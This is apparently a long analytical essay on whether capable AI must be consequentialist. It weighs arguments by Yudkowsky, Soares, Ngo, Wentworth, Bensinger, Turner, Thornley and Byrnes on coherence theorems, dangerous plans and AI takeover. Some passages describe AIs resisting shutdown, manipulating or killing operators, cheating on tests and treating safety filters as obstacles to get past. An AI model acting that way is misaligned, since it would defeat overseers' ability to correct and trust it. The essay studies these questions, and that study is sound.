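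Soares infers from the two claims that an AI pursuing the wrong target would treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle. Persistence alone does not imply this. A builder renovating a kitchen will work around late deliveries, a burst pipe and an electrician who falls ill, but will stop if the customer cancels the job. The builder wants to finish the kitchen in the behaviourist sense, since he gets past many kinds of obstacle, but he doesn't try to get around the customer's decision.

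In the 2021 notes, Soares had given a reason to think an AI like this builder would be hard to make. He compared a plan that hits a distant target to a laser that must refocus in fog and redirect itself when it meets mirrors. Shutting the AI down is like scattering the beam, and changing its goals is like putting up mirrors. Developers want the plan to correct for every disturbance except these two. Yudkowsky called it a good analogy. He added that people at a workshop had spent several days inventing systems that would let their operators shut them down, and others had refuted every proposal. These failures suggest that the exception is hard to write into a formal design. They are weaker evidence about trained systems, which could learn the exception from examples, as people do. If the exception proves equally hard to train, the argument extends beyond behaviourist wanting towards unrestrained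 consequentialism, in which no other motive or limit reliably overrides the pursuit of the outcome.

Byrnes lists some other ways out. An AI might pursue long-term goals but have motives that never make betraying its developers attractive, even in unfamiliar circumstances. He considers this sound in principle but has doubts about putting it into practice. People could also keep humans in the loop and decline to build AIs that carry out long tasks by themselves, though there would be economic pressure against this. Byrnes agrees with most of what Soares says but concludes that nothing in the essay proves by itself that humanity is doomed.

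Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case for general readers in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, using "want" in the same behaviourist sense. They argue that training that rewards success at hard tasks will also reward persisting when something goes wrong, because persistence is an effective way to succeed. In one of their examples, from 2024, OpenAI's model o1 faced a security challenge on a server that had failed to start. It found a way to start the server itself and obtained the secret it was looking for. This shows persistence, but the testers had given o1 that target, so it doesn't show that the model wanted anything of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in a separate chapter that AIs will not end up with the wants their developers intended, so they treat the two claims that Soares distinguished in 2023 separately.

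### Consequentialism as a convergent tool

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, by Raemon, who helps run the forum LessWrong, paraphrases a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who supported the premise. Wentworth argues that consequentialism is instrumentally convergent, meaning that it helps with most goals, as power and self-preservation do. It is a fairly simple and effective way of getting things done, so anything good at achieving goals will tend to approximate it.

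Wentworth then imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most plans near the top involve consequentialism and acquiring resources. Most of these also acquire resources in ways that conflict with human values, because those values are complicated and few plans would happen to respect them. For example, if a plan had to get ten independent yes-or-no details right, only about one in a thousand would do so by chance. He emphasises that at this point in the thought experiment nobody has chosen a plan or acted on one. He thinks people look for the problem in the AI that makes the decision, when it is already present in the difficulty of the search.

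The consequentialism premise was supposed to support the doom argument where instrumental convergence could not, but Wentworth's case for the premise relies on a kind of convergence itself. His argument isn't circular, because it concerns the usefulness of a way of thinking rather than the usefulness of power. But it does have the gap that Thorstad identified between what would help an agent and what the agent will pursue. The gap is wider here in one respect. An agent that already chooses by consequences may pursue power because it sees that power would help, but a mind that does not yet choose by consequences can't adopt consequentialism for that reason. Something outside the mind has to select for consequentialism, such as evolution or a training process that keeps whatever scores well. So the argument requires that training finds consequentialism, not just that consequentialism is one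 of several things that would score well.

Ngo objected along these lines in the comments on Raemon's post. He suggested replacing "cure cancer" throughout with other tasks: beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, proving the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture about prime numbers), founding a billion-dollar company, and up to taking over the galaxy. The argument fails for chess, since chess programs beat grandmasters without gathering resources. Ngo was willing to grant it for taking over the galaxy. Since the argument has the same structure in every case, he asked what puts curing cancer among the dangerous tasks.

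One commenter suggested that danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, while founding a company is both hard and entangled. Ngo found this sensible but asked why danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or twice that level. Another commenter gave the example of a company that has to sell a real product against established competitors, arguing that any AI that could do this would have to outwit its rivals, and that it would not be a big step for it to realise it could outwit people in general.

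Ngo agreed that a highly agentic AI would do all these tasks better. But he argued that a system might do them very well without being highly agentic, so selecting for good performance need not produce a highly agentic AI. He noted that humans took over the world before they solved the Riemann hypothesis, because evolution had made them much better at tasks like taking over the world than at tasks like proving theorems. An AI could instead be better at tasks like proving theorems.

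We also can't predict from Wentworth's list what a particular AI will output, because its training may heavily favour some kinds of workable plan over others. If his argument succeeds, it establishes plan selection and gives a reason to expect that many of the selected plans will call for resources and power. Behaviourist wanting would follow only if training also made the system's own conduct consequentialist.

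### Coherence theorems

Other arguments for the premise rely on mathematical theorems. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, sets four conditions on an agent's preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
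- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, then for any third lottery Z it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

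An agent meets all four conditions if and only if one can assign a number u(x) to each outcome x so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, Σ p(x)u(x). Suppose a woman likes tea best, then coffee, then water, and is indifferent between getting coffee for sure and a lottery with a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of water. Her utilities could be 1 for tea, 0.7 for coffee and 0 for water.

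Money pumps are meant to show what goes wrong when an agent breaks a condition. Yudkowsky described one to Ngo. A trader swaps five apples for, say, a melon on Monday. On Tuesday he swaps the melon for two oranges, then the oranges for four apples. He made each trade willingly, but he has one apple fewer than before, and he prefers five apples to four. His preferences run in a circle, which violates Transitivity. If he starts with twenty apples and repeats these trades, after sixteen rounds he has four left, too few to trade for another melon.

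The argument from coherence generalises this example. It relies on the idea of a dominated strategy, which is worse than some available alternative in at least one way the agent cares about and better in none.

1. Unless an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AIs will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So it will be possible to represent sufficiently advanced AIs as maximising expected utility.

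People who use the argument often go on to say that such an AI will probably seek resources and resist being shut down.

Shah had objected to this last step in 2018. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises the objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function, including behaviour that isn't goal-directed, so maximising some utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. For example, a robot that only waves its left arm perfectly maximises expected utility if its utility function assigns 1 to the exact history in which it waves its arm in just this way and 0 to every other history. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise says that any observed history is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history highest.

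The *Comment* accepts Shah's logic but holds that he misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021) also argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, whose title claims a force towards such behaviour, which is weaker than logical implication. The existence of an arm-waving robot doesn't refute the claim that pressure towards coherence tends to push agents towards pursuing goals.

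A defender can also say that training would never produce the robot's utility function, because developers grade AIs on results and a system that wastes its time waving or trading in circles gets a poor grade. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on the grading, which would push an AI towards pursuing results even if nobody had ever proved a theorem about coherence.

Another way to avoid Shah's trivial cases is to restrict what the agent may care about. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) considers a world in which each action has exactly one result, and assigns value only to the state of the world at some final time. This rules out a utility function that rewards arm-waving for its own sake. Suppose an agent can reach either of two final states from each of two rooms. If it goes to one state from the first room and to the other from the second, and strictly prefers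 the state it ends in each time, no ranking of the final states fits its behaviour. Coherence therefore constrains behaviour in this set-up, but only because the agent is assumed to care about nothing except how things end. That assumption is close to the premise in dispute, and it excludes an agent that also cares about keeping promises along the way.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, disputes the claim that incoherent agents are liable to pursue dominated strategies. He checked the theorems people cite for this claim and found that none establishes it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem contain nothing about dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments show that an agent can be led into guaranteed losses, but only when its degrees of belief break the rules of probability, and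 these arguments put no conditions on its preferences. The Complete Class Theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes Completeness and Transitivity.

Thornley concentrates on Completeness. Suppose someone must choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If it doesn't, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. No utility function can represent her preferences, because it would have to give the egg and the album equal utility, and the added dollar would then make the egg's utility higher.

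There is a money pump for her as well. She can keep the egg with a dollar, or give both up and then choose between the album and the egg alone. She doesn't prefer the egg with a dollar to the album, so she may give both up. She doesn't prefer the album to the egg alone, so she may then take the egg, and she ends up a dollar poorer. But her preferences don't force her to make both choices. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down. Under this policy, once she has given up the egg with a dollar, she takes the album. He shows that the policy protects an agent from every money pump for Completeness. It also never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones.

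The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four conditions in 2022, but Thornley points out that the arguments for the other three assume the fourth, Completeness. One commenter called the title of *There are no coherence theorems* "straightforwardly wrong" and said that Thornley needed a more compelling case against Completeness and had to consider other ways of defending it. The complaint about the title is partly about what counts as a "coherence theorem". On the substance, the burden of proof seems to lie with those who use the theorems to infer how advanced AIs will behave. Their inference requires every such AI to have complete preferences, and Thornley has described a way for an AI to lack them without being worse off.

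His objection doesn't show that advanced AIs will lack goals. The woman with the egg and the album could pursue either of them with great determination, and she would still prefer more money to less. She could be a consequentialist without having a utility function. The arm-waving robot has a utility function but isn't a consequentialist, so the theorems alone don't establish even plan selection. They do give some reason to expect that an agent that already cares only about outcomes will pursue them consistently.

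### An ideal that real minds approximate

Yudkowsky thought that the more capable a mind becomes, the more closely it will approximate the ideal of expected utility maximisation. He did not claim that capable minds are perfectly coherent, or that they calculate utilities. He told Ngo that humans contain fragments of consequentialism, and that what humans do works only to the extent that these fragments resemble the ideal. He compared people who object that a real mind isn't an expected utility maximiser to someone who thinks an engine needn't obey thermodynamics because it isn't the idealised engine from the physics textbook. He thought expected utility was the only known ideal of this kind, with "a dozen mathematical spotlights" pointing at it.

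He saw signs of this among humans, suggesting that the peculiarities of human thought begin to fade around the level of Einstein or von Neumann, who helped develop utility theory. Ngo replied that the first AIs to surpass people will be only somewhat less broken than people, and that humans differ greatly in their goals, styles of reasoning and the rules they accept, depending on the culture that raised them.

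Thermodynamics can predict which engines will fail, and Ngo wanted consequentialism to yield similar advance predictions. In a later exchange reproduced in Shah and Yudkowsky, he said he couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky's idea was precise enough for that or was closer to an evocative metaphor. He compared his position to hearing the financier George Soros say that some event was a prediction of his theory of reflexivity. Since Yudkowsky found the full idea so hard to explain, Ngo asked for impressive predictions that had been made with it beforehand. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test. He compared consequentialism to probability theory, which people trust without expecting it to lead to the discovery of a planet, as Newton's theory of gravity did. He said the proper question was how one knows that real systems come close to the abstraction. Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether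 the abstraction made sense, because he didn't have it in his head as Yudkowsky did.

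## Are successful plans dangerous whatever the planner is like?

It is hard to settle whether real minds come close to Yudkowsky's ideal, and some pessimists try to make their case without settling it. They argue that the plans that would achieve a very hard goal are themselves dangerous, so it matters little what kind of mind comes up with them.

### A time machine that makes paperclips

Yudkowsky used to tell people to think of a paperclip-maximising AI as a malfunctioning time machine. The machine has no thoughts or desires. It produces whatever output will in fact lead to more paperclips, and if killing its builders would lead to more, it produces an output that gets them killed. In a 2021 debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that this would be a fact about reality, not about paperclip maximisers. In his view, a search is dangerous because it is strong and effective, and the details of how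 it works matter much less.

The idea came from a story he never published, in which a trip back in time had to be consistent with everything that led up to it. The people who built the time machine died because they would have prevented the trip if they had lived, although nothing in the loop of events was aimed at killing them.

Yudkowsky also hoped the image would stop people from imagining a superintelligence as stupid, the way they imagine characters in stories. If a person can think of a way to get a million paperclips, the machine will get at least a million. He acknowledged that a real superintelligence would be much weaker than the machine, because it would have to rig a lottery to be sure of winning, whereas the machine could in effect pick the winning numbers even if the draw were truly random.

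Ngo asked why a strong search shouldn't have blind spots, or rules that override it. The time machine has neither only because Yudkowsky described it that way. Ngo then asked why training should produce strong general searchers more often than other agents that score well. Yudkowsky said that it depends on how hard one optimises, and returned to his argument that training tends to find shared patterns of problem-solving. That argument may be right, but it concerns which minds training produces, and the time machine is no evidence for it because it wasn't produced by training.

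Later Ngo asked whether developers could get a planner to spend 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system would be lethal if it designed nanomachines and spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. He said the share would have to be so small that the system never finished the thought. That standard is very demanding, but it applies to the planner, and a planner that met it would be safer than one that didn't, even if both were doing the same work.

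### A random plan and an oracle

Rob Bensinger used a random draw instead of a time machine in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). By a "plan" he means a sequence of actions that pushes the world towards some state that is hard to reach. Someone draws a plan at random from all those that could be written in some formal language, weighted by length. They know only that it would achieve a superhumanly ambitious goal, such as fast whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer at high speed). Bensinger thinks carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

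Bensinger gives three reasons. Inventing brain emulation usually requires knowledge and technology that could also do many other dangerous things. A plan is more likely to work if it includes gathering resources and eliminating threats. And humans are a resource, because their bodies and food are made of useful matter, as well as a threat, because they could build a rival AI. Bensinger accepts that some successful plans are safe, but he believes the vast majority are not. He therefore calls it a misconception that the danger comes from something murky about "agents". *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* reproduces a reply in which Ngo objected that agents which try to achieve goals were exactly what he was worried about.

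One commenter on Bensinger's essay agreed that a random successful plan would probably be deadly, but for a different reason from Bensinger's. The commenter thought that a short plan for something so hard would probably consist of running a program that turned out to be an extremely intelligent AI, which made the argument mostly circular. Bensinger replied that this only added a step, since the plan would still kill everyone. But if the plan is deadly because of the AI it creates, we need a reason to think that this AI is deadly, which the argument was supposed to provide without making any claims about AI minds.

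Another commenter doubted that dangerous plans would dominate a draw that favours short plans, since a plan that includes taking over the world might be longer than one that doesn't. Weighting by length usually halves a plan's weight for each additional binary digit, so a safe plan ten digits shorter than the dangerous ones has the same weight as 1,024 of them. Dangerous plans would have a clearer advantage if the draw favoured plans with a high probability of success. But the commenter noted that Bensinger would then be assuming an AI that tries to maximise that probability, rather than one that takes the first plan that seems good enough.

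Wentworth's case of curing cancer is closer to something people might actually do. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, he and Raemon discuss an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Raemon imagines a careful researcher who asks the oracle for a plan, inspects it, and refuses to carry it out if it is unfriendly. Raemon says the researcher may not be able to tell which plans are unfriendly, and may have to read a great many before reaching a good one. Wentworth agrees. He thinks most of the workable plans would be hostile to human values, whereas people imagine asking for 100 plans and finding about half of them reasonable. Raemon adds that training the oracle to give only reasonable-seeming plans might not help, because it could learn to give harmful plans that look reasonable.

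Nobody builds AI by drawing plans at random, so Bensinger needs a second claim to connect his thought experiment to real systems. He says that current machine learning is on track to produce things that are more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of a civilisation of human von Neumanns, though he admits in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation. He argues that people usually trust plans because the plans are weak or come from human brains, whereas AI systems lack human psychology and won't stay weak. He also says that a safe AI would need internal machinery that draws from a much narrower range of plans, and that training might produce only the appearance of such machinery. These worries are reasonable, but they are about what AI minds will be like.

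Quintin Pope, a critic in the comments, pointed out that one can describe any planner as drawing at random from some distribution. A person choosing a holiday, for example, draws from a distribution in which beaches are common and war zones are rare. Pope argued that Bensinger could not conclude doom without saying much more about which plans training makes likely and how this differs from human learning. Another commenter thought the difference alone was enough, since there is no reason to expect an arbitrary different distribution to favour the plans that humans favour. Pope replied that people also learn in different ways without all becoming enemies, and that training on human data makes networks at least somewhat humanlike.

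### Most goals and most plans

In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Alex Turner, who wrote his doctorate on where instrumental convergence comes from, disputes Bensinger and Zack M. Davis's claim that instrumental convergence is a fact about the space of possible plans and not about AI psychology. Turner uses "AI psychology" to mean anything that affects how an AI computes its next action, including its goals, rules of thumb and search methods. He argues that predicting that an advanced AI will choose dangerous plans requires assuming something about how it chooses. He doesn't argue that such an AI would be safe.

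Turner first separates two claims. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most *goals* give an AI reason to do similar things, such as seeking power. Bensinger claims that most *plans* which achieve a hard goal are dangerous, which Turner calls success-conditioned convergence. Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose nearly every workable plan for brain emulation is deadly, but few other goals require deadly plans. Success-conditioned convergence would then hold for brain emulation, while an AI with a randomly chosen goal would probably have no reason to seek power.

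Turner agrees that the world limits what any planner can do. He imagines standing in a long hallway with a one-way door at each end, one leading to apples and the other to bananas. He has only a few minutes, so no plan will get him both fruits, whatever his tastes. But the hallway doesn't determine which door he goes through.

He represents the planner as a function *f* that takes the set of possible plans and returns one of them. People who say that the danger is in the task itself are, he argues, assuming a particular function:

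f_pure-success(Plans) = argmax_{p ∈ Plans} SuccessProbability(p)

This planner returns whichever plan is most likely to succeed and ignores everything else about it. A commenter on Raemon's post gave the example of an oracle that looks for the surest way to beat a chess grandmaster. It might tell its user to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster would then realise that the user knows about his affair, and lose on purpose.

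Turner compares the pure-success planner with one that picks only from the safe plans. The safe planner will succeed less often, and he calls the difference the alignment tax. If the pure-success planner would succeed 80% of the time and the safe one 70%, the tax is ten percentage points. The world determines how large the tax is, but an AI's willingness to accept it depends on what the AI is like.

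Some goals, such as Turner's example of torturing everyone forever, have no safe plan, so the danger comes from the task. For goals where safe plans are as easy to find and as likely to work as dangerous ones, any danger comes from the planner. Most goals people care about, including brain emulation and curing cancer, are presumably somewhere in between, so the danger depends on both the task and the planner.

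Turner's last point is that "most" plans being dangerous has no definite meaning until someone says how much each plan counts, because there are infinitely many possible plans. Similarly, half of the whole numbers are even when listed in the usual order, but they can all be listed in another order in which nine out of every ten are even. Bensinger weights plans by length, but an AI that hates lying gives almost no weight to plans that depend on lies, however short they are. Any choice of weights is an assumption about which plans the AI will tend to produce, so Turner concludes that success-conditioned convergence can't be independent of AI psychology. He says the same of instrumental convergence, since his own theorems about power-seeking require assumptions about how an agent turns goals into actions.

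### How much a filter would help

Turner mentions an honest AI with an imperfect safety filter. Such an AI might reject a dangerous plan and keep looking until it finds a safe one. Some invented numbers show how much this could help. Suppose that 100 plans would achieve some goal and 90 of them are dangerous. A planner that chooses at random ends up with a dangerous plan 90% of the time. Now suppose that it rejects 95% of the dangerous plans it draws and none of the safe ones, and draws again after each rejection. It accepts an average of 4.5 dangerous plans and 10 safe ones per 100 draws, so it ends up with a dangerous plan about 31% of the time. If 99 of the 100 plans are dangerous, a planner with the same filter accepts an average of 4.95 dangerous plans for each safe one, so it ends up with a dangerous plan about 83% of the time.

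If a share *d* of successful plans is dangerous and the filter misses a share *m* of those, the probability of ending up with a dangerous plan is *dm* / (*dm* + 1 − *d*).

| Successful plans that are dangerous | No filter | Filter rejects 95% | Filter rejects 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 31% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 99% | 83% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 98% | 50% |

The bottom row roughly matches the earlier case of a plan that has to get ten yes-or-no details right by chance. With twenty details, only about one plan in a million would be safe, and even a filter that missed one dangerous plan in a thousand would hardly help. The pessimists can argue that human values involve far more than twenty details, so no realistic filter would be good enough.

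However, a planner doesn't have to draw plans at random and reject the bad ones. Nearly all strings of letters are gibberish, but people don't write by producing random strings and throwing away the gibberish. Plans that work are also extremely rare among possible plans, yet the pessimists expect a capable AI to find them. If training can teach an AI to build plans that work, the rarity of safe plans doesn't by itself show that training can't also teach it to make those plans safe. The difficulty may be that developers can check whether a plan worked more easily than whether it was safe.

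How a planner chooses among plans also matters. Suppose again that 90 of the 100 plans are dangerous and that the filter catches 95% of them, but that every dangerous plan is more likely to succeed than any safe one. The planner now tries plans in order, starting with the most likely to succeed, until one passes the filter. It reaches a safe plan only if the filter catches all 90 dangerous ones. If the filter's mistakes are independent, this happens only about 1% of the time (0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 0.01). The planner therefore ends up with a dangerous plan about 99% of the time, compared with 31% when it drew at random from the same plans with the same filter.

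This is the pessimists' strongest case, because it shows how a strong search for success can defeat a fairly good filter. But the high figure depends on a planner that puts success first and treats safety as a check to get past. A planner that preferred safe plans would start at the other end of the list.

### When counting possibilities is enough

A commenter on *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* observed that Turner's "psychology" is a probability distribution over ways of behaving, whatever goes on inside the AI. Under so broad a definition, the claim that the danger depends on AI psychology is almost trivially true. A more serious objection is that facts about what is possible are often good predictors, even when exceptions are possible in principle.

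Another commenter gave the example of two equal containers of gas joined by an open sliding door. Someone who closes the door will not trap more than 55% of the particles on one side. Even with only 1,000 particles, the probability of finding more than 55% of them in the left-hand container is less than one in a thousand, and real containers hold vastly more. A device that tracked the particles and opened and shut the door very quickly could trap that many, but when a person closes the door, the best first explanation of the result is that very few arrangements of the particles are so uneven. In the same way, "most programs that would create a mind upload also kill humanity" might be a good first explanation of why a particular AI that created one would kill people. The commenter claimed only that Turner hadn't shown that the two cases are different, not that they are alike. Turner replied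 that it would still be wrong to blame the space of programs *rather than* the way people generate programs from it.

The gas example works because an ordinary door doesn't select particles. A planner has to select, since nearly all possible plans fail, so in this respect a capable AI is much more like the device that tracks particles than like the door. We already know that it can pick out very rare plans, so to predict which ones it will pick, we need to know what it selects for, and counting the possibilities is of little help.

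### Which planners training produces

A defender can reply that the prevalence of dangerous plans affects what a planner can choose from and also helps determine what kind of planner people end up with. If safe plans are rare or unlikely to work, an AI that insists on them will fail more often. Training that rewards success will then favour AIs that don't insist on them, and so will a market in which customers buy whatever gets results.

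Turner says one could validly conjecture that optimising hard for success will, by default, produce planners that select dangerous plans, largely because unsafe plans are so common. He presents this as a weaker claim that might be true, but he has neither proved nor refuted it. He also notes that an argument from economic competition still requires reasoning about AI psychology, because it concerns how developers and their AIs trade off safety against success.

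The conjecture is plausible, but its strength depends on training. An AI learns to prefer dangerous plans only if they earn more reward than safe ones on its training tasks. For example, a model that learns by fixing software bugs gains nothing from a plan to seize power, because it can fix the bugs without one. It may gain from cheating on the tests, and if developers don't notice, it may learn to treat checks as obstacles. If they notice and penalise the cheating, training discourages this habit. So the disadvantage of safe plans for brain emulation can't shape a planner trained only on easier work, except through general habits it learned there.

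Turner's conjecture is a version of the consequentialism premise, and the pessimists need it or something like it to get from dangerous plans to dangerous AIs. If the danger is in the plans, they don't have to assume that the AI wants anything in the behaviourist sense, because a deadly plan can kill people even if humans carry it out. The AI only has to select plans, but it must select them for success, and no other consideration can reliably override that. This requirement makes unrestrained consequentialism the strongest grade of the premise. A planner that reliably rejected plans that kill people would still select its plans by their outcomes, and it could face the same range of deadly options without choosing any of them.

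## Could an AI be generally capable without being a consequentialist?

Yudkowsky's version of the premise is about what developers will build by default, not every possible mind. Critics have responded by describing AIs that might be very capable but lack some part of consequentialism: planners that never act, systems that act from trained habits, systems that imitate people, and agents guided by virtues or rules.

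### A planner that never acts

Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about Ngo's planner, which only writes plans for people to read and would plan the evacuation of an imaginary city as readily as a real one.

Yudkowsky doubted that it would help to have people carry out an AI's plan instead of letting the AI act directly. Suppose an AI designs nanomachines, which are machines built at the scale of molecules. It could send DNA sequences straight to a laboratory that makes proteins, or people could read the sequences and retype them into an email. The retyping makes nobody safer if the people can't tell what the sequences will do.

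Yudkowsky conceded more about imaginary situations. He agreed that a planner which cared only about hypothetical problems was a coherent idea, and that it would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". But he argued that training a system on hypothetical problems might not produce one that cares only about them, just as natural selection for reproduction didn't produce animals that explicitly aim to reproduce. A plan that would kill its operators in the imaginary situation might also kill the real operators. And someone could describe the real world to the planner as its next hypothetical problem, which would make it as dangerous as the agent people had feared, without giving it any new drive or concern.

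Soares pointed out, on behalf of future readers, that the planner only describes actions that would work, whereas an agent takes them. Yudkowsky accepted this but thought that one more line of code would turn the planner into the agent. He is right that it would take little code. A short program could request a plan from the planner, carry out the next step, feed back the result and repeat. Together, the planner and the program would keep steering towards the goal around obstacles, which is wanting in the behaviourist sense, although the planner alone wants nothing. So the planner is an exception to the idea that great ability requires wanting, but only until someone adds the program. The danger of the combination would still depend on which plans the planner tends to choose.

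Ngo also suggested limiting the planner to short, high-level plans, which would leave less room for anything that worked against the people carrying them out. Yudkowsky replied that the danger depends on how hard the system has to work to come up with the plan. He could easily write a safe program that printed "Hey Richard, go save the world!", but it would be useless. Coming up with a short, useful plan that people couldn't have thought of themselves still requires a deep understanding of many complicated things.

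Yudkowsky conceded most in the case of mathematics. He thought it plausible that an AI could become superhuman at proving formal theorems without being agentic, by combining many memorised patterns with an outer process that directs the search. But he objected that this wouldn't save anyone. He expected that within three months to two years of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly human breadth of ability, too many groups would have systems capable of destroying the world. He therefore thought somebody had to use an early one for a "pivotal act", a feat powerful enough to stop the others. "If you can save the world using a rock," he said, "I can build you a very safe rock." A theorem prover isn't generally capable, so it doesn't refute the premise that general competence must be consequentialist. But Yudkowsky's objection here was that safe systems are too weak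 for a pivotal act, not that they are impossible to build.

### Trained habits

During the 2026 dispute over Amodei's essay, a LessWrong commenter suggested that the underlying disagreement might be about whether future AIs will rely more on consequentialist reasoning or on *shaped cognition*. Shaped cognition is competence that consists of trained habits of doing the right kind of thing.

The commenter imagined two programming agents. A consequentialist agent looks for the actions that would maximise the probability that the software gets written, and finds that taking over the world is one way to raise it. A shaped agent has learned to do the kinds of things that produce good code, so it doesn't think in those terms. It may understand the argument for taking over the world but won't act on it, just as a person can admit that an argument is logically sound, feel unmoved by it, and do something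 else.

This proposal is more ambitious than one Yudkowsky considered in 2021. He imagined an AI that designs nanomachines much as a beaver builds dams, using specialised abilities and never learning enough to understand the larger picture that includes people. He thought this was possible but would not happen by default, though he counted it among the more plausible miracles that could be named in advance. The beaver-like AI is safe because of what it doesn't know, so it might become dangerous if it learned more. The shaped agent already knows that seizing power would help with its task, and its safety depends on what motivates it, which learning more about the world need not change.

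According to the commenter, research on human expertise finds that in most established fields, reasoning from consequences is error-prone and a mark of novices, while experts see the right thing to do and do it. An experienced driver, for example, brakes before she could have compared the results of braking and swerving. People also run much of their lives by doing what everyone else does, which often works better than deciding everything from first principles.

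The commenter didn't claim that habits are enough for everything. Putting astronauts on the Moon would have been impossible without consequentialist reasoning. People also combine habits with consequentialist reasoning. A programmer who tries three fixes and keeps the one that passes the tests is selecting by results, but only among fixes that her training suggested. Shaped cognition therefore includes some plan selection, but not a search across everything the agent could possibly do, which would include taking over the world.

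The commenter's opponent argued that we can learn little about consequentialism from ordinary expertise, because people fail or do only moderately well for so many reasons. In the opponent's view, its power shows when competition is cut-throat, a few competitors can succeed far beyond the rest, and nothing artificially limits time or resources.

Competition does reward results, but a competitor can get results without searching for them. Blitz chess, in which each player has only a few minutes, is fiercely competitive, and strong players rely heavily on recognising good moves at sight. The opponent's argument works better in new situations. A general facing a weapon that nobody has used before has no similar battles from which to form habits. The limits of shaped cognition therefore depend on how much of the work people want from AI is new in this way, and on how well trained habits carry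 over to it.

Neither side settled this. The commenter thought that language models seemed to run mainly on shaped cognition, and that nobody had given a strong argument why more capable ones couldn't be kept that way. The opponent replied that there was a strong argument that didn't depend on any facts about AI, but chose not to give it there. The commenter said they didn't trust their own argument enough to risk building an AGI.

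### Abilities copied from people

Byrnes is as pessimistic as Yudkowsky about where AI is heading, but he doesn't think ability as such requires consequentialism. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he asks how an AI could do something as impressive as founding and running a company for years. Random actions would practically never add up to a successful company, so something must explain how the AI finds actions that do. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice.

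One is consequentialism. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system tries things out and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. In model-based planning, a system uses a model of the world to predict the results of different actions, and picks the action with the best result. Researchers designed both methods to find actions that maximise an objective by any available means. Byrnes says that such systems are ruthless by default, when they work at all, and that people who worked with them before language models became dominant will confirm this. For example, if the objective includes "it's bad to lie", the system tends to end up with "it's bad to get caught lying".

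The other explanation is imitation. Developers train a language model to predict what people would write next, and then have it write that. It can produce a sensible business letter because people have written many of them. Most of the people it imitates aren't ruthless, so it isn't ruthless by default either. In February 2026, Byrnes thought that language models got their abilities almost entirely this way. In an earlier essay, *Foom & Doom 2*, he accepted that Claude's apparent niceness is some evidence in favour of current language models, but argued that future AIs would be different.

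If Byrnes is right about imitation, general competence does not always require consequentialism, because a language model can be competent across a very wide range of subjects without being a consequentialist. But he still thinks superintelligence requires it. In his view, if language models keep relying on imitation, they will never get far beyond what people already know, and someone will eventually reach superintelligence by another method. Otherwise, someone will find a way to take language models far beyond what people know. Byrnes believes both routes require the full power of consequentialism, and so lead to ruthlessness unless someone invents a way to prevent it.

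Byrnes's main support is a thought experiment. Humans went from the Stone Age to modern science without anyone giving them the answers. He imagines millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world inside, running for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make similar progress, the models would need to keep good new ideas and discard bad ones. If they kept whatever seemed right to them, he argues, their errors would build up. For example, if each round of learning preserved 99% of what was sound in the round before, less than 1% would be left after 500 rounds. Something has to test the ideas, and he thinks this test must ultimately be consequentialist. In his view, as the models learned more from the test, what they had learned from people would matter less, until nothing remained of their original niceness.

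Several commenters objected that developers already combine the two methods. Developers first train a model to imitate human text (pretraining) and then train it further with RL, which makes up a growing share of training. Byrnes answered that a company could use more computing power for RL than for pretraining and still get most of the model's abilities from pretraining. His argument depends on whether RL becomes so important that almost none of pretraining's effects remain.

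This reply makes Byrnes's view harder to test, since he can always say that pretraining still dominates in a well-behaved model that has had a lot of RL. But when someone asked what would change his mind, he was specific about what would surprise him, as few others in this debate have been. He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, trained a model by RL from a random start, and got one that wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if RL had gone so far that the model's written reasoning was no longer recognisable in any language, and the model still wasn't ruthless. He added that being confused wouldn't necessarily change his mind, because he might find another explanation.

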